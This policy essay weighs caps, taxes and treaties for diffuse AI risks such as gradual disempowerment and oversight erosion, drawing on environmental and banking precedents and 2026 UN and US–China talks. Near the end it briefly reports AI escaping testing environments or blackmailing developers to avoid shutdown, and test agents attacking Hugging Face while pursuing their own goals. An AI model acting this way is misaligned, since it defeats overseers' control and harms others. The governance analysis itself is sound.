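AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies can count the agents on their own platforms, as Anthropic already does, but a company that had to halve its number of agents could give each remaining one twice as much work. A cap on the total hours that agents run would prevent this, though the company could still get more work done in those hours by making its agents faster.

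The unit would be more useful if it measured what agents can do to other people. A regulator might give a weight of 1 to an agent that sorts files, 10 to one that can spend money and 100 to one that can dismiss staff. Those weights are invented, and nobody has measurements to justify them. A cap on the money that agents may spend without a person's approval would avoid some of the guesswork, since the euro is already a common unit.

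Robots are easier to count because each is a physical object made in a factory, although *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts important disputes over what counts as a robot. For example, a self-driving car and a dishwasher both do work that people used to do, so either could arguably qualify.

### A minimum share for people

A rule that people must make at least 40% of decisions would address the loss of human influence most directly, but it would be easy to evade. Suppose a company makes 1,000 decisions a year, of which people make 300 and AI makes 700. The company could leave all 700 with AI, have its staff decide another 167 matters that are trivial, such as the colour of each folder, and report that people made 467 of its 1,167 decisions, or just over 40%.

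Lawmakers could prevent this by listing the decisions that count, such as prison sentences or benefit appeals. The 40 review desks go further by guaranteeing a capacity instead of a percentage. The ministry could automate as many appeals as people were happy to leave to AI, as long as everyone who wanted a human reviewer could have one. An inspector would still have to check that the reviewers read the files.

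This is the only one of the four caps whose unit is close to the harm. It works best in public services, where a government can list the decisions and employs the people who make them. It would be far harder to apply to a whole economy, where there is no agreed definition of a decision.

### What critics say about caps

Critics can object that compute is a poor proxy for lost influence. A studio might use more compute on one animated film than a benefits agency uses all year to decide every claim. Compute is more closely linked to how dangerous a model is, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that some researchers doubt that training compute is a reliable guide even to that, and want thresholds that combine several measures.

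Weighting compute by use could help, even if the weights are inexact. The Montreal Protocol uses the highest value when scientists could give only a range for a chemical's effect on ozone. A treaty could similarly give compute used for benefit decisions ten times the weight of compute used for films. But the weight on benefit decisions would be a political judgement, unlike the ozone estimates, which chemists could test in a laboratory. A cap on total compute is better understood as a way to slow change and give institutions more time to adapt than as protection for any particular kind of influence.

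A cap may also encourage people to use everything it permits. Companies may treat permits as property, and governments may come to see the limit as a safe level. Firms might expand before the rules begin so they can claim a larger share. The ozone treaty largely avoided this by using 1986, the year before countries signed, as its baseline. The first two problems matter less if the cap is low enough for full use to be tolerable and governments can cancel permits without compensation.

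The way permits are allocated can also favour incumbents. Free permits based on past use would reward the companies that had already deployed the most AI. An auction is more open, but the richest bidders are often the same companies. Plan A would auction permits and pay the proceeds to citizens. At its figure of roughly $200,000 per robot, permits for ten million robots would be worth $2 trillion, so the right to issue them would confer great power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's complaint that the plan "creates state-administered scarcity rents", meaning profits that exist only because the state restricts supply. The reply denies that the plan would create a global central planner.

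*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that paying out the proceeds would spread the income but leave a narrow group owning the compute and robots. A household could receive a generous dividend and still have no control over how the owners used those machines.

Finally, activity may move to countries outside the agreement. A hospital could send its scans to a foreign data centre in seconds, and customs officers would not detect the transfer. Counting consumption as well as production would make the hospital's own country responsible, as it does for CFCs. But the ozone treaty is easier to apply to products that contain the chemical. Members agreed only to study whether they could restrict goods made with CFCs that no longer contained any, and an insurance decision made with foreign AI resembles those goods.

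Chips offer more leverage. The MIRI draft presumes that members will refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. As long as members control the supply chain, a country outside it could keep running the chips it has but would struggle to replace them.

### A tax on each unit

A government could instead charge for each unit of AI activity and let companies decide how much to use. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, suggest a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The seller would collect it where customers use the model, so moving the data centre abroad would not avoid the tax. But a company that ran a freely available model on its own computers would buy no tokens and might pay no tax.

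The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with caps in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew exactly what each unit was worth to its users could reach the same total with either. When she is wrong about that value, a tax lets the total change, while a cap holds the total and lets the cost change. The better choice depends on whether an unexpected total or an unexpected cost does more damage.

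Suppose she expects the first unit of AI activity to be worth 100 to its users, the second 99, and so on. A tax of 40 and a cap of 60 units would give the same result. Now suppose every unit turns out to be worth 20 more than she expected.

| | Tax of 40 on each unit | Cap of 60 units |
|---|---|---|
| Units used | 80 | 60 |
| If every unit does 40 of harm | The best possible total | Society forgoes a net benefit of 200 |
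| If using more than 70 units causes a collapse | Collapse | No collapse |

When every unit does the same harm, the tax is better, because the extra 20 units are worth more to their users than the harm they do. When there is a threshold, the cap is better. Weitzman's formula for straight-line costs and benefits gives the expected advantage of the tax as

σ²(c − d) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the units' value, c is how quickly that value falls as people use more, and d is how quickly the harm from an extra unit rises. In the row with constant harm, σ is 20, c is 1 and d is 0, so the formula gives 200. If d is greater than c, the result is negative and the cap is better.

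For AI, the choice between a levy and a cap therefore depends on the kind of harm. In the earlier example of 100 firms, every adoption did the same harm, so a levy would work well. A hospital system that could no longer function after losing its last few hundred experienced doctors would need a cap. Where nobody knows whether there is a threshold, as with the loss of influence over a whole economy, a government could tax each unit and also set a cap well above the expected total.

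Rising efficiency also weakens a tax. If the number of operations a task needs falls by two-thirds each year, a fixed tax on each operation adds only 1/81 as much to the task's cost after four years. A tax on tokens might stay effective longer, since a model can become cheaper to run without writing fewer tokens, but developers could change how much text each token represents.

A tax would also replace some of the revenue that governments lose when AI takes over paid work, which is part of its appeal to Irwin and colleagues. But a finance minister who depends on token sales has a reason to want more of them, as in the tax loop. Auctioned permits create the same incentive, although a minister bound by an international cap could not sell more permits without the other members' consent.

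## Can states reach agreements on diffuse risks?

An international cap binds a state only if its government has agreed to it, and no international police force can make a government agree. A treaty therefore has to give each state a reason to join and to stay. The economist Scott Barrett calls such a treaty "self-enforcing".

### When states gain by joining

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) argued that such treaties tend to attract many members only when they achieve little. A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows why.

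Suppose each of 100 states could restrain its use of AI. A state that did so would lose 10 units of benefit, and every state, including itself, would gain 3. No state would act alone, because it would lose more than it gained. If all 100 acted, each would lose 10 and gain 300.

Suppose some states sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Three members would each pay 10 to receive 9, so they would do nothing. Four members would each receive 12, a net gain of 2, so they would act. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then stop paying and the state that left would receive nothing. But the treaty stops at four of the 100 states, because a fifth would get only 5 as a member (15 minus 10) and gets 12 without paying if it stays out.

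If the benefit to each state were 0.11 instead of 3, restraint would leave members better off only once 91 states had joined. Despite the large membership, each would then gain just 0.01, and even if all 100 states joined, each would gain only 1.

Negotiators can avoid this problem by penalizing states that stay out, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade bans. If the members' trade restrictions lower every outsider's payoff by 8, the fifth state gets 4 outside and 5 inside, so it joins, as does every state after it. The members must still be willing to impose the restrictions, which may hurt their own exporters.

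Uncertainty about thresholds makes agreement harder. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports a laboratory experiment in which Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of people decide how much to contribute to avoid a catastrophe. Most groups cooperated to avoid the threshold when they knew where it lay, but cooperation collapsed when they knew only the range it fell within. Nobody knows whether there is a threshold for losing control of an economy to AI, or where it would lie.

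The political scientists Miles, Underdal and colleagues reached compatible conclusions by comparing 14 real agreements in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002). They found that states did worst when a problem set their interests against one another and scientists understood it poorly.

### Scoring the three risks

This research suggests five questions to ask about any problem. The table scores each risk on each question from 0 (bad for a treaty) to 2 (good), so the highest possible total is 10. The scores are rough judgements. CFCs would get close to 10.

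| | Gradual disempowerment | Correlated failure | Oversight erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see the harm? | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Do a few actors control most of it? | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Are there cheap substitutes? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can outsiders verify conduct? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does a state gain by joining? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1** | **7** | **4** |

Gradual disempowerment does badly on almost all the conditions that help states reach agreement. It is hard to detect, because it can look like prosperity and few of its proposed indicators have good data. A handful of companies make the best models and chips, which helps, but millions of employers decide how to use them. The alternative to AI labour is human labour, which is more expensive and which firms are abandoning. A state that limits its use of AI labour bears the full economic cost itself, and its rivals may profit.

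Correlated failure is a more promising subject for agreement. When a shared tool fails, everyone notices at once, although a sector can go for years without a failure. There are few large suppliers, so regulators know which companies to contact. A second supplier or a staffed fallback costs money but doesn't require a hospital to give up AI. An inspector can watch a fallback drill, though it is harder to show that two suppliers' models make different mistakes. States also gain from sharing information, because a fault that appears in Chilean hospitals may reach Portuguese ones a day later.

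Oversight erosion is an intermediate case. Inspectors can detect it by planting errors and seeing whether people catch them, but few governments would let foreign inspectors do this in their courts or ministries. The relevant actors also include every employer that uses AI. The gains from joining an agreement vary greatly by sector. A country benefits little if another country's doctors keep their skills, but two nuclear powers each benefit if the other's officers actually check an AI system's warnings.

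The totals are only a rough guide, because one bad score can be enough to make a treaty fail. A low score for gains from joining can also mean that states have reason to act without waiting for others. For example, a government that protects its own hospitals from a shared fault gets most of the benefit itself.

### Air pollution: measure first, cut later

States have dealt with diffuse harm before. In the 1970s, sulphur from thousands of chimneys across Europe fell as acid rain on Scandinavian lakes, and no single power station was to blame. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution set no numerical limits. Its members first funded a shared monitoring network under a 1984 protocol, then agreed in 1985 to cut sulphur emissions or their flow across borders by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

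The network let scientists estimate how much of each country's pollution landed in each of the others. Suppose country A emits 500 kilotonnes and 10% lands in country C, while country B emits 800 kilotonnes and 5% lands there. C then receives 50 kilotonnes from A and 40 from B. With these estimates, negotiators could move beyond equal percentage cuts. A 1994 protocol set different targets for different countries, based partly on how much acid the soil and lakes downwind could absorb without damage.

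By 1993, the 21 parties to the 1985 protocol had together cut their sulphur emissions by more than half, according to the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the convention. How much the treaty contributed is disputed. Britain refused to sign the protocol, but its emissions also fell, partly because power companies switched from coal to gas.

Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a way to score such treaties in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (2000). Their score is

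(N − A) / (N − O)

where N is what emissions would have been without the treaty, A is what they actually were, and O is the level that would have been best for all the countries together. If N is 100, A is 80 and O is 40, the treaty has achieved a third of what it could. Helm and Sprinz found that the European agreements had made a difference but fell well short of the best outcome.

The weak point is N, which nobody can observe. Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova (2005) tried to account for countries that already planned to cut sulphur being the most likely to ratify the 1985 protocol. After that adjustment, they found that the protocol itself had no detectable effect. Their result doesn't rule out an effect of the wider convention, because its monitoring may have influenced those plans.

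An AI agreement could follow the same sequence, starting with monitoring and adding limits later, but it would lack comparable estimates of which countries harm which. If employers in one country automate to keep up with employers in another, no one can yet measure how much of the resulting loss of human influence came from abroad.

### Banks: charging for importance to the system

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound. The crisis showed that a sound bank could fail because of its connections to others, and that a large bank's failure could bring down many more. In 2011, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, added a capital surcharge for banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide.

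The Committee scores each large bank on size, complexity, cross-border business, connections to other financial firms and how hard it would be to replace. Each score is roughly the bank's share of the total for all the banks in the sample. A bank with an average share of 2.5% scores 250 points, which puts it in the band from 230 to 329 and adds 1.5 percentage points to its capital requirement. If its risk-weighted assets are $1 trillion, it needs $15 billion more capital. Surcharges can range from 1 to 3.5 percentage points.

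Under this bright-line rule, a bank's score depends on what all the other banks do, so the assessment extends beyond the individual firm. The rule is not a treaty, and the Committee's standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. Most large financial centres have done so, with local variations.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in 2021 that the reforms for such banks had made them better capitalised and that the benefits exceeded the costs. But economists at the European Central Bank and elsewhere found that some banks shrank the relevant activities just before supervisors measured them at year-end. In 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year to stop this.

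Credit Suisse met its capital requirements, including a surcharge, but still needed a state-backed rescue by UBS in March 2023. Defenders of the rules can reply that customers had lost confidence in the bank's management, which capital cannot restore. A more basic limit is that the score measures the damage one bank's failure would do, not how likely banks are to fail together because they hold similar assets. The risk of failing together is the closer parallel to hospitals that share a model.

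Regulators could still adapt the method to AI. They might score each supplier by the share of hospitals that depend on it and by how long those hospitals would take to replace it, then require the highest scorers to pay for more fallback capacity. The European Union has taken a step in this direction for finance. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, allows regulators to designate technology suppliers as critical to financial firms and oversee them directly.

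### Paris: pledges without penalties

The 2015 Paris Agreement covers the most diffuse harm of the three, and nearly every state joined it. Each government has a legal duty to choose its own target for greenhouse gas emissions, report its progress and submit a new target every five years, but no legal duty to hit the target. This resembles the design described earlier for human oversight, which attaches precise procedures to a general aim.

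The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projects warming this century of 2.3 to 2.5 °C if states keep all their pledges, and 2.8 °C under existing policies. The projections were 3 to 3.5 °C when states adopted the Paris Agreement. Global emissions still reached a record high in 2024.

Analysts disagree about how much of the improvement to credit to the agreement. Solar power became far cheaper over the same period, which would have reduced emissions anyway, though government targets helped create the market that drove prices down. The agreement also failed to keep its most important member, the United States, which left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The other members imposed no penalty. Barrett's model would predict this outcome for a broad treaty that is costly to obey and that members can leave without punishment.

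A Paris-style agreement on AI would probably be the easiest to sign. Governments could pledge to keep a certain number of human reviewers or to run fallback drills. But AI negotiators would have to build an equivalent of the national emissions inventories, measured in tonnes, that climate negotiators could start from.

### Should narrow red lines come first?

Advocates of starting with red lines argue that governments can agree only on clear, narrow prohibitions for now. *Drawing the Line* (2026), by the human rights and technology organisation Global Partners Digital, calls for enforceable red lines as "the minimum common denominator for accountability". It distinguishes harms that better design can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, and would prohibit the second kind. It argues that these prohibitions would only apply existing human rights law, so states wouldn't have to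 accept new obligations.

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes an even narrower version, proposed by security experts in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit lines to stop AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems on its own. Such lines fit Barrett's conditions well because very few states are involved and each fears the other's mistakes as much as its own. Even so, neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them.

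The acid rain case counts against starting with prohibitions. Europe began with a vague convention and a monitoring network, and agreed on limits later. If early attention goes to prohibitions that need no measurement of totals, nobody builds the instruments that an agreement on diffuse harm would need. Global Partners Digital's text shows that red lines can miss diffuse harms. It opens with automation bias and the loss of human agency, but the red lines it names cover mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing and manipulation. None of these would apply to a doctor who relies too much on a tool that makes mistakes but doesn't manipulate.

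Kulveit and colleagues give the main argument for coordinating on diffuse risks. If some countries forgo the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those "where the population is most disempowered". If a cautious country grows by 3% a year and an otherwise identical rival grows by 6%, the cautious country's economy will be 56% as large as its rival's after 20 years. It may then have to copy its rival to defend itself, or trade on terms the rival sets. Kulveit and colleagues cite MacInnes and colleagues (2024), who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

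If the gap is that large, however, the temptation to stay outside an agreement is just as large. States would therefore struggle to keep a treaty for the same reason they need one. The argument is also weaker for measures that do little economic harm, such as a yearly fallback drill, which a country can require without its rivals' consent.

A third option is to rely mainly on domestic law. A government can tax AI revenue, require employers to retrain the staff they replace, stop one supplier from dominating a sector and guarantee a human reviewer for benefit appeals. Most of the affected review desks, hospitals and junior jobs are each inside a single country, whose legislature can act without waiting for 190 others. The bank surcharges show that regulators can coordinate such laws without a treaty.

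This option depends on a government that is willing and able to use its powers. If most people came to live on state payments, the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could turn the legislature, which is supposed to protect citizens, into one of the institutions they most needed protection from. Many governments also lack the staff. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports UN figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 AI incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

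The best option may differ by risk. Coordinated domestic rules like those for banks suit correlated failure, while the military side of oversight erosion needs an agreement between rivals. For gradual disempowerment, domestic law can protect particular services, but none of the three options clearly addresses competition between states.

### The Global Call's deadline

The organisers of the Global Call wanted states to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. By late November, governments were still discussing whether to begin talks. At a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states "to begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted them to finish within a year. He described a framework based on principles, and Mediafax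 notes that the summit did not aim for a treaty or binding rules.

Two declarations came close to the organisers' smaller goal of a UN resolution or ministers' statement to start negotiations. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, governments and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call from Paris for independent assessments and better incident reporting. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Testing and reporting would help to enforce red lines, but neither declaration opened negotiations on what to prohibit.

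Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the Paris principles should be a condition for access to markets. If large economies imposed this condition, they would be using the same kind of pressure that brought outsiders into the ozone treaty. But the principles mainly concern individual models, so they would not address most diffuse harm even if every state joined.

Guterres himself came closer to the subject at Bridgetown, where he warned that power was moving "from States, from governing institutions to a small number of companies and persons", and called this the biggest transfer of power in human history. This is a structural risk, but it involves power passing to a few people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that people in general will lose power. In July, UN News (2026) reported his warning that governments and citizens will lose influence over where AI leads if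 it keeps advancing without common rules.

### The UN rights chief's appeal

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave the campaign its most prominent support of the autumn. On 7 September he asked the countries that host AI development or are part of its supply chains to agree on international red lines. He complained that "a handful of men have almost unlimited power over AI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

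As his clearest example of a line, he said AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". An evaluator could check a model for both behaviours, but those checks would not measure the concentration of power, the diffuse problem he also named.

### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China matter most for any AI agreement, and after a summit in Washington in September they announced a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI", but both give the same purpose, "to exchange views on risks and benefits". That wording is broad enough to include job losses or dependence on AI, but it doesn't commit either side to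 discussing them.

Later statements suggest a narrower agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a system for notifying each other of incidents, not to discuss comprehensive governance. One of them, Kyle Chan of Brookings, thought the channel would focus on events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a hospital instead became unable to work without AI, there would be no such event to report.

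The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November came closest to addressing oversight erosion. Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

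An officer can be "involved" in decisions while approving every recommendation in two seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Jiang's proposals include a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. An agreed definition could include a minimum review time or regular tests with planted errors, which would allow a narrow military agreement to cover part of a diffuse risk.

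A broader agreement looks unlikely while the US maintains its present position. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

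### The UN's panel and dialogue

Diffuse risks get their firmest recognition in the UN's scientific work. The General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Panel's *Preliminary Report*, released on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including "economic implications" and "cultural & individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety". The Panel also warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. This is a particular danger when harm builds up over years.

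In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. The Panel warned that "a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries" and that governance must now deal with agents as well as models. One member called for "system-level assurance, covering both the AI itself and the system around it". This would extend assessment beyond a single model, but the brief is mostly about agents that pursue their own goals, with less on ordinary tools that work as intended.

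The Panel cannot turn any of this into rules because its mandate, as CADE explains, is to assess the science and not to prescribe policy. States discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution that created the Dialogue included human oversight and the social and economic implications of AI among its topics, so a government can raise diffuse harm there without changing the agenda. But the Dialogue has no power to bind anyone.

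Global Partners Digital has asked the Panel to prioritise evidence that would inform red lines. Governments could also ask it to work out how countries should count human reviewers and measure fallback capacity and dependence on particular suppliers, much as Europe's monitoring network did for sulphur. The Panel's next annual report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.
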